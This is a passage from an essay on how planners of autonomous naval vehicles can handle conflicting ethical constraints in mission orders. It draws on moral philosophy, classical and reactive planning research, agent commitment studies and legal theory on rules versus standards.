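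Danaher instead disputes the first step, arguing that a machine can learn from a large set of examples without anyone giving it a list of principles. This objection has become stronger since 2015, because many driving systems now learn this way. It offers little to a naval planner, however, because if nobody can state what a machine has learned, the planner cannot put it in orders for a commander to read and approve.

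Danaher also asks whether moral judgement is worth having if it comes with more mistakes of other kinds. A weapon can fail to notice a relevant fact, judge wrongly, or carry out a sound decision badly. Purves and his colleagues accept that machines may make fewer mistakes of fact and execution than people do. In Danaher's example, a soldier with sound judgement selects the wrong target 20% of the time, and a weapon with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. Over 100 engagements, the weapon would select 15 fewer wrong targets. Purves and his colleagues answer that fighters must also act for the right reasons, but that is a weak justification to offer the people whom the weapon would have spared.

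The argument has less force against a vehicle that follows mission orders, because the people who wrote the orders have already made the moral judgements. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine must make its own moral judgements to be both good and generally intelligent. A submarine that searches two areas and goes home needs to make far fewer of them. McDowell's point still applies to its planners, because some of their judgements, such as those about proportionate force, are hard to express as yes-or-no constraints.

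### Rules that conflict without being inconsistent

Two rules in a plan can conflict without being badly written, according to an argument the American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus made in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980). By her definition, which McConnell quotes in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts* (1988), a set of rules is consistent if, in at least one possible world, people could obey all of them whatever happened there. Consistent rules may therefore still conflict in the actual world.

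Marcus illustrates this with a simple card game. Two players divide a shuffled pack and turn over their top cards at the same time. The rules are that black cards beat red cards and that high cards beat low ones. If a red ace meets a black two, each player wins under one rule and loses under the other. The rules are consistent because some shuffles never produce such a pair, but this is a low standard. A red card faces a lower black card in 4 out of 17 random pairs, so an average game of 26 turns has about six conflicts.

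The naval constraints on shipping lanes and surface vessels are consistent in the same way, because a vehicle in deep, empty water can obey both. That consistency does not help a vehicle trapped by a fishing boat in 15 metres of water. McConnell makes this objection with the example of a defence lawyer, who must keep a client's secrets and must also tell the court if the client lies under oath. The lawyer could easily fulfil both duties in a world where clients never lied, but a lawyer whose client has just lied still has to act. McConnell objects that theories that permit dilemmas recommend incompatible actions.

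Marcus did not think a ranking would remove all such conflicts, because one principle can conflict with itself. Greenspan (1983) explains Marcus's view with a doctor who ought to save each of two equally needy patients but can save only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* uses the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a guard tells a mother to choose which of her two children will live, or he will have both killed. The same duty to save a child applies equally to both, so she cannot choose between them by ranking duties.

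Anyone who thinks that such a person really ought to do both things has to give up a widely held principle. Write O(A) for "the agent ought to do A". The contradiction arises as follows:

- In a dilemma, O(A) and O(B) are both true, but the agent cannot do A and B together.
- If someone ought to do A and ought to do B, they ought to do both: O(A) and O(B) imply O(A and B).
- If someone ought to do something, they can do it. The agent can therefore do A and B together, which contradicts the first line.

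Designers face a similar choice in practice. The naval method gives a single yes-or-no result for all the constraints on a goal, much as the second line combines two duties into one. A designer who rejected that step could let the vehicle meet the more important constraint and record that it broke the other.

Some philosophers point to guilt as evidence that dilemmas are real, since people often feel it whichever option they choose. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) replies that breaking an obligation may call for an explanation, an apology or compensation without giving grounds for guilt or blame. Planners can act on this point without settling whether dilemmas are real. If their orders make a cargo ship abandon a delivery to help people in distress, the company still owes its customer an explanation and perhaps a refund.

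Marcus's most useful conclusion for planners is that, because conflicts depend on circumstances, people should arrange their lives and institutions so that fewer arise. Planners can do this by moving a search into deeper water, waiting until the breeding season ends, or sending a second vehicle. German law applies the same idea by confining driverless cars to approved areas.

Nyholm recounts a stronger view from Allen Wood, a critic of the trolley problem. Wood thinks that in many trolley cases there is no fact about what the agent should do, and that the only real moral issue is how anyone let the situation arise. He cites the novelist Dorothy Allison, who was asked whether she would use a single lifeboat to save one person or five. Allison refused to choose and asked why nobody had provided more lifeboats.

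Planners cannot prevent every conflict. They cannot stop an enemy from using the preserve to escape a pursuer that must stay out of it, and once the people are in the water, somebody has to decide where the lifeboat goes.

Even if one vehicle's orders contain no conflicts, they may still conflict with another vehicle's. McConnell describes two parents who have each promised a daughter the same kind of doll, when the only shop in town has one left. Neither parent faces a dilemma, but they cannot both keep their promises. Two survey ships might have orders to shelter from a storm at the same berth. Each ship's orders would pass a review on their own, so someone has to check both sets together.

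### Making norms more specific

In *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990), Henry Richardson proposed resolving conflicts between norms without ranking them, by making one of the norms more specific. This means adding details such as where, when, how or to whom it applies. He thought philosophers relied too heavily on deducing an answer from a fixed principle, which fails when two principles conflict, and on weighing principles against each other by intuition, which gives other people little to examine.

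The pursuit of the enemy submarine shows how this works:

- Original norms: "keep contact with the enemy submarine" and "stay out of the preserve".
- More specific norm: "keep contact with the enemy submarine from waters that are open to you".

The pursuer can now obey both norms by waiting at the boundary and listening. Richardson set conditions on such changes. Anything that satisfies the new norm must also satisfy the original, so replacing pursuit with an unrelated task does not count as specification. The added details must also be relevant to the original norm.

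Paulo (2016), in *Specifying Specification*, describes specification as a highly acclaimed method for keeping an ethical theory's foundations connected to its use in particular cases. It suits mission planning well, because planners already write places, times and distances into their orders. It also produces a written rule that a reviewer can read and dispute. The "unless" clauses in rules for care robots similarly limit when a rule applies.

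But planners could have changed the other norm instead, to "stay out of the preserve unless you are following an enemy submarine", which also removes the conflict but sends the vehicle in. Critics of Richardson's method suspect that people choose between such versions by weighing the preserve against the pursuit, and only then write down the result. Richardson answers that the better version is the one that fits best with the other norms people accept and the reasons for them. The second version fits better if the law that created the preserve already exempts warships in pursuit, and the first fits better if the law deliberately refuses that exemption. When the other norms support both versions equally, planners still have to choose.

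Richardson also expected people to keep revising their norms as they met new cases. He treated most norms as general rules that allow exceptions. A vehicle applies its constraints without exception until someone changes them, so planners have to stop specifying norms when it sets out.

### Three claims about a correct ranking

Critics of advance rules often treat three different claims as one: that no correct ranking of the competing priorities exists, that one exists but nobody can write it down, and that someone could write it down but not in time. Planners can get some idea of which claim applies to their case by showing experienced officers the full records of past incidents and asking what the vehicle should have done.

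| Claim | What the officers' answers would suggest it | What it means for a narrow mission |
|---|---|---|
| No correct ranking exists | They disagree, and further facts do not help | Planners can still choose and defend a response |
| Nobody can write it down | They agree, but no rule they write predicts their answers to new cases | The plan fails where it depends on that judgement |
| Nobody can write it in time | They agree and can state a rule, but only because of facts that emerged during the mission | The plan fails in those cases |

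The test is rough. Officers may disagree because some of them are mistaken, or agree because they had the same training.

A mission plan can still be justified if no correct ranking exists. When two options are equally defensible, a planner who picks one has done no worse than a captain who picks one at sea, and other people can examine the planner's choice beforehand. Planners would only have to stop claiming that their choice was the only right one. Ross's view that duties have no general order is even less of an obstacle to planning, because it allows a right answer in each particular case.

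If a correct ranking exists but nobody can write it down, whether planners can rely on rules made in advance depends largely on what the vehicle has to recognise. To map an empty stretch of seabed, it needs depths, distances and times, which planners can specify. To guard a harbour, it may need to recognise hostile intent, which an experienced officer might see without being able to define. Even a narrow task, such as deciding whether to fire on one approaching boat, can depend on such a judgement. Planners would have to leave that decision to a person, and if no person could answer in time, they should not send the vehicle.

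Lack of time is the most serious difficulty for mission orders because it can make a plan fail even when its writers agree on every value and can express them all. A narrow task reduces the number of situations the orders must cover, though not necessarily to a manageable number. Ethan's ranking copes better with unfamiliar combinations of known dangers, but it also fails if nobody listed that kind of danger. Reasoning during the mission would let the vehicle use later facts, but Hart's second handicap would remain if people had never decided what they wanted in such a case.

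Some of these gaps are ordinary oversights. For example, planners may not have known that people swim in the search area in August, but a local harbour master could have told them before the launch.

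## How much a plan can foresee, and when to revise it

A harbour master's warning about swimmers adds one fact to the plan, but planners also have to consider how facts combine. Twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether swimmers are present, the battery is low or the link works, can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. In the late 1980s, planning researchers debated whether anyone could prepare a response to every combination.

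### An action for every situation

A classical planning program starts from one known situation and produces a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. Marcel Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed giving the program only the goal and having it produce a "universal plan", which prescribes a reaction to each situation the robot might meet. In Schoppers's example, a robot stacks blocks while a baby knocks them over. The robot doesn't need a new plan after each interruption, because it can look up an action for whatever arrangement the baby leaves.

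Two years later, Matthew Ginsberg's *Universal Planning* defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to basic actions. With n independent yes-or-no sensors there are 2ⁿ situations, so even if the only decision is whether to act, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ plans. A circuit of g logic gates can be wired in at most 16ᵍ(g + n)²ᵍ⁺¹ ways, so small circuits can represent only a tiny share of these plans. Ginsberg concluded that the circuit for a typical plan grows exponentially with the number of sensors.

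Solving Ginsberg's formula for g gives a minimum size for a typical plan. The last column assumes a reviewer who reads one entry every ten seconds, eight hours a day, with no days off.

| Features | Situations | Gates needed, at least | Time to read every entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 31,000 | 1 year |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 20 million | 1,000 years |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 15 billion | 1 million years |

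A modern chip could easily hold the 20-feature plan, but an officer approving it would need a year to read it. Reading time therefore limits the size of mission orders more than computer memory does. The naval school's 15-entry branch table stays readable because the top level receives reports without the features behind them.

Ginsberg also considered plans that cover only some situations. If the robot follows such a plan blindly, it will sometimes do things unrelated to its goal, which Ginsberg thought tolerable for walking or a video game but not for tasks that need thought. Alternatively, some entries in the table can be instructions to stop and plan, such as an order to consult the commander. But the planners have to mark the situations that call for stopping, so they must at least foresee that those situations will be difficult.

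Ginsberg objected to planning for every situation, but accepted that people can prepare for any event with a fair chance of happening, and perhaps for those with only a slight chance. In any other situation, the robot must either replan or remain limited by its designers' decisions. Mission orders can therefore still cover a lot, as long as the people who write them don't claim to have covered everything.

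### Regularities that shorten a plan

Ginsberg's count treats every possible plan as equally likely, including those with no pattern. David Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the same argument would make vision impossible, since the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have regularities, and a designer can use them to shrink the problem.

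Chapman demonstrated this with Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of labelled blocks. Ginsberg had argued that universal plans could not handle stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake", because nine blocks allow more than 9! = 362,880 situations. Chapman ran Blockhead on 45 blocks, which allow about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. It acts correctly in all of them, and the circuit that makes its decisions has 152 gates.

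Blockhead manages this by ignoring almost everything. To free a block from under a pile, it moves the top block of the pile to the table and repeats until the pile is gone. It never checks which blocks are in the way, so it treats piles that differ only in their blocks' labels as one situation. It also keeps track of its place with a few movable markers, whereas a universal plan has no memory.

The 152 gates depend on a separate visual system that finds blocks and moves the markers. In the demonstration, that system read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation instead of working them out from an image. A submarine would have to use sensor data to distinguish a fishing boat from a dinghy full of refugees. Chapman's result shows that a short plan can cover a vast number of situations if perception can reduce them to the few facts that matter.

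Schoppers also defended storing reactions for whole classes of situations, which uses more memory but saves time when the robot has to act. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) answered by distinguishing plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that store the results of earlier planning for some situations. Mission orders belong to the second group because their branch table, though it has no blanks, doesn't cover everything that can happen at sea.

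In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Backstrom thought that neither side had settled the question rigorously. They asked whether there is always a universal plan that is small, quick to use, and certain to reach the goal whenever the goal is reachable. Small and quick here mean that the plan's size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They proved that no such plan exists for some families of problems, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Dropping the limit on either size or running time makes the task easy in principle. A huge table can give quick answers, and a small program can search for a new plan at every step if its running time is unlimited.

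Their proof uses a problem in which the robot makes a series of irreversible yes-or-no choices and has to satisfy a long list of requirements, each of which can be met in up to three ways. The robot can reach its goal only if some set of choices meets every requirement, so a complete plan would have to detect whether the requirements conflict. Ethical constraints that cannot all hold pose a similar problem. But the theorem is about what happens as such lists grow, and people can check six constraints on a five-goal mission by hand.

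### When exceptions undo the saving

An ethical exception need not make a plan much longer. For example, "unless someone is drowning there" adds one line to "Stay out of the preserve." Ten exceptions in a fixed order of priority need only ten lines, even though their conditions can combine in 1,024 ways. A ranking is therefore a regularity in Chapman's sense, and it lets Ethan's short policy cover any set of labelled routes.

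The saving disappears when exceptions interact. Suppose a submarine leaking oil could enter the preserve to help a swimmer. The right choice may depend on how bad the leak is, whether the swimmer has a life jacket, whether another boat is close and whether birds are nesting. If each of these has two values, there are 16 cases. If a bad leak always ruled out entry, one line would cover eight of them. But officers might accept a bad leak when the swimmer has no life jacket and no boat is near, and reject it when either fact changes. If no pattern links their answers, planners have to write all 16, and each further fact of this kind doubles the number.

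Ginsberg's example is chess, in which moving one piece by a square can completely change the best move. Ethical judgements are probably more regular than that, since most people would rescue the swimmer in most of the 16 cases. W. D. Ross's view that duties have no general order implies only that some judgements don't follow a short rule.

### Plans as partial commitments

Even a short plan can become outdated. The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), explained why people still commit to plans and when they should reconsider. People have limited time to think, so they settle some matters early and leave the details for later. Someone who decides on Monday to take Thursday's ferry doesn't have to compare the ferry with the train every day. They still have to find out when it leaves, and they can turn down a lunch invitation for Thursday without weighing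 lunch against the trip.

A plan saves this effort only if people resist reopening it. A cancelled ferry is a good reason to start again, but a slightly cheaper train ticket is not. Bratman judges people's habits of reconsidering as well as their individual decisions. Someone with sensible habits can be reasonable in keeping to a plan even when thinking again would have changed their mind.

Ethan is one of the belief-desire-intention programs that computer scientists developed from these ideas. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe beliefs, desires and intentions as critical to good performance when an agent has limited resources for deliberation. In *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains*, Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers (1987), who also worked on this approach, describe a mobile robot that can start acting on a partly worked-out plan, so it doesn't commit to details too early. Naval mission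 orders are similarly partial, since they specify the area to search but leave the route to the middle level of the software.

*Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) formally defines when an agent may drop a goal. In the strictest version, the agent keeps a goal until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. A looser version also lets the agent drop a goal when the reason for having it no longer applies. The naval reports of success and failure correspond roughly to the two strict conditions. A constraint report adds another ground for stopping, because the vehicle could still achieve the goal but is not allowed to continue.

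Naval orders differ most from Bratman's account in having no equivalent of the looser condition. The traveller knows why they wanted to take the ferry, so they can tell when the trip has lost its point. The submarine is given a goal and a list of conditions for abandoning it, but not the purpose of the patrol. If the two countries sign a ceasefire while it is under water, it will keep pursuing the enemy until a listed condition is met. Planners who want the vehicle to reconsider must specify in advance which events should trigger this, and the vehicle must be able to detect them.

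### Agents that reconsider rarely or often

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested different approaches to when an agent reconsiders its plans, using a simulated world called Tileworld. The agent moves around a grid with obstacles. Holes worth varying numbers of points appear at random and disappear after a while. The agent chooses a hole, plans a path and scores the points if it arrives in time. They measured the agent's effectiveness as its score divided by the maximum available.

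They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's speed, how long the agent took to plan, and how many steps it carried out before it reconsidered. A "bold" agent carried out its whole plan before considering another, while a "cautious" one reconsidered after every step. The world kept changing while the agent planned, so the agent lost time whenever it reconsidered.

All the agents did worse as the world changed faster. Bold agents did better than cautious ones when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time confirming plans that were still good. When it changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, because they gave up on holes that had disappeared and noticed new ones. Slower planning reduced the advantage of reconsidering often. Bold agents also improved when they reconsidered in response to particular events, such as when the hole they were heading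 for disappeared.

A simplified calculation shows why the best habit depends on the rate of change. Suppose that reconsidering takes c minutes, that something overturns the plan every T minutes on average, and that the vehicle works for τ minutes between one reconsideration and the next. Each change then goes unnoticed for about τ/2 minutes. The time lost for each minute of work is roughly

c/τ + wτ/(2T),

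where w is how much worse a minute spent on an outdated plan is than a minute spent thinking. The loss is smallest when τ = √(2cT/w).

If c = 1, T = 50 and w = 1, the vehicle should reconsider every 10 minutes, and it then loses 0.2 minutes for each minute of work. It would lose 0.25 minutes if it reconsidered every 5 minutes, and about 0.43 if it reconsidered every 40. If the world changed four times as fast, the best interval would fall to 5 minutes.

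### From lost points to ethical conflicts

The relation between the rate of change and the time needed to think should hold for ethical conflicts too, since a vehicle cannot respond to a change it has not noticed. It needs to check more often in a harbour at noon than over an empty stretch of seabed. But the simulations measured average scores, and a vehicle cannot make up for injuring a swimmer by completing more surveys, the way an agent can make up the points for a missed hole at the next one.

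In the calculation, a more serious harm means a larger w. If a minute on an outdated plan is 100 times as bad as a minute of thought, the best interval falls from 10 minutes to 1, and the vehicle spends as long thinking as working. A quicker check avoids this problem. If checking whether a swimmer is near takes 0.6 seconds, the same formula gives an interval of 6 seconds. With a constraint branch, the vehicle can therefore monitor a few serious conditions almost continuously and otherwise keep to its plan, like the bold agents that watched for particular events.

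The experiments are also a limited guide for planners because an agent in Tileworld knows how many points each hole is worth. Reconsidering therefore tends to lead it to a better choice if it has time. A submarine that reconsiders whether its pursuit justifies disturbing a preserve may have no such values for the pursuit and the preserve, and thinking again will not supply them. H. L. A. Hart's rule-makers left the same gap by never deciding how much quiet to give up for children's play.

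Changing course in the simulation also affects no one else. At sea, other ships depend on a stand-on vessel to hold its course, and the officer who approved a plan needs to know that the vehicle will follow it. The finding that cautious agents score higher in a fast-changing world therefore doesn't settle whether a vehicle should be free to revise an ethical decision. It supports frequent checks of conditions that people have already chosen.

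### The cost of deciding early

Lawmakers face a similar choice about timing. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) compared rules, which are laws whose content is set before people act, with standards, whose content is set afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard because a court decides what counts as excessive after someone has driven.

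Rules usually take more work to create, since someone has to investigate the right speed first. Standards usually take more work to use, because drivers have to guess what a court would decide and courts have to work it out. If a law applies often, the work saved on each use makes up for the extra work of writing a rule. If it seldom applies, it may be better to wait and investigate only the cases that occur. Kaplow added that people are more likely to comply with a law if they can easily find out what it requires beforehand.

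*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is, since a law can be simple or complex whether it is decided early or late. The distinction matters for mission orders because critics often object that a fixed response is crude. "Go home after any breach" is crude, but planners could write a detailed response in advance, and a hurried supervisor could also give a crude one during the mission.

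To adapt the comparison to a vehicle, let D be the cost of drafting and testing a branch, and n the number of times the conflict is likely to occur while the plan is in use. Let L be the cost of each late decision, including the delay. Let e and ℓ be the average harm per conflict from wrong early decisions and wrong late ones. Settling the conflict in advance costs D + ne, and deciding each time costs n(L + ℓ). Deciding early is therefore cheaper if

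n(L + ℓ − e) > D.

Suppose a branch takes 40 hours to draft and test, and asking a supervisor takes 2 hours of staff and ship time. A wrong decision wastes 30 hours of survey work. The fixed response is wrong 5% of the time and the supervisor 1%, so the expected loss is 1.5 hours with the fixed response (e) and 0.3 hours with the supervisor (ℓ).

| Times the conflict occurs | Cost of settling it in advance (hours) | Cost of deciding each time (hours) |
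|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47.5 | 11.5 |
| 50 | 115 | 115 |
| 200 | 340 | 460 |

Deciding early saves time only if the conflict occurs more than 50 times. If the fixed response were wrong 10% of the time, deciding early would never save time, because its errors would lose 3 hours per conflict, more than the 2.3 hours a late decision takes in total.

The courts Kaplow describes can decide slowly because the driver has already acted, but a supervisor's answer has to reach the vehicle before it acts. Suppose one request in ten gets no reply, and each unanswered request uses up 50 hours because the vehicle waits and has to start again. A late decision then uses an average of 7.3 hours, and drafting a branch saves time overall from the seventh conflict on.

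Frequency matters less when the harm is severe. If a distress call has a 1% chance of occurring while the plan is in use, spending 40 hours drafting a branch for it is worthwhile if the branch would prevent harm equivalent to more than 4,000 hours of work when the call comes. That is about two years of one person's work, and few planners would value a life at less. But expressing a death in hours assigns life a weight relative to working time, and a planner who ranks life strictly above working time would draft the branch without calculating.

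Planners cannot treat every rare conflict this way. Drafting branches for a thousand different conflicts, each with a 1% chance, would take 40,000 hours, and only about ten of those conflicts would occur. A supervisor could decide those ten in 23 hours, at 2.3 hours each. A ranking like Ethan's can be a better use of drafting time than a thousand branches because people draft it once and it covers many conflicts.

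The numbers also change with use and fleet size. When a supervisor has settled the same conflict several times, planners can put the answer in the next plan, much as a court's precedent turns part of a standard into a rule. In Waymo's blackout, a larger fleet raised n, and the queue for remote staff raised L.

### Conditions for settling a conflict in the plan

None of these researchers lists conditions for settling an ethical conflict in a mission plan. The four conditions below are an inference from their work, and planners can test each one before departure.

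| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| The vehicle recognises the conflict in time to act | Stage the conflict in the expected waters and weather, and count the missed and late detections |
| A short rule gives the right response | Have experienced officers judge a set of cases, write the rule from half of them, and check it against the other half |
| The facts behind the response will last until the mission ends | In records of similar missions, count how often those facts changed in a way that would have altered the officers' answer |
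| Deciding early costs less than deciding late | Estimate the five quantities from past missions and check whether n(L + ℓ − e) exceeds D |

Whoever approves the plan should set the pass marks before seeing the results, because it is tempting to lower the mark for a plan that has already taken months to write. A rule that matches the officers in 95 cases out of 100 may be good enough for choosing between two survey areas but not for deciding whether to fire.

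Planners' response to a failed test should depend on which condition failed. A vehicle that can't detect the conflict will not follow the branch or call anyone, so it needs better sensors or an easier area. If no short rule matches the officers' judgement, a person should make the decision. If the facts often change, planners can still settle the conflict by making the change a trigger, provided the vehicle can detect it. If deciding early is worse than deciding later, they can leave the decision to a supervisor, as long as the estimate of L includes the harm done when no reply comes.

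The submarine's pursuit into the marine preserve could pass all four tests. The boundary is on the chart, and trials can measure how accurately the vehicle knows its position. If officers agree that this pursuit does not justify entry, planners can write the rule in one line. The boundary will not move during the patrol, and the submarine would have to come up to transmit a request for permission, which could lose the enemy submarine anyway. A swimmer in distress inside the preserve would change the officers' answer, so the planners would have to add that as a trigger. The trigger would probably fail the test of recognition, because the submarine would be following its target at depth.
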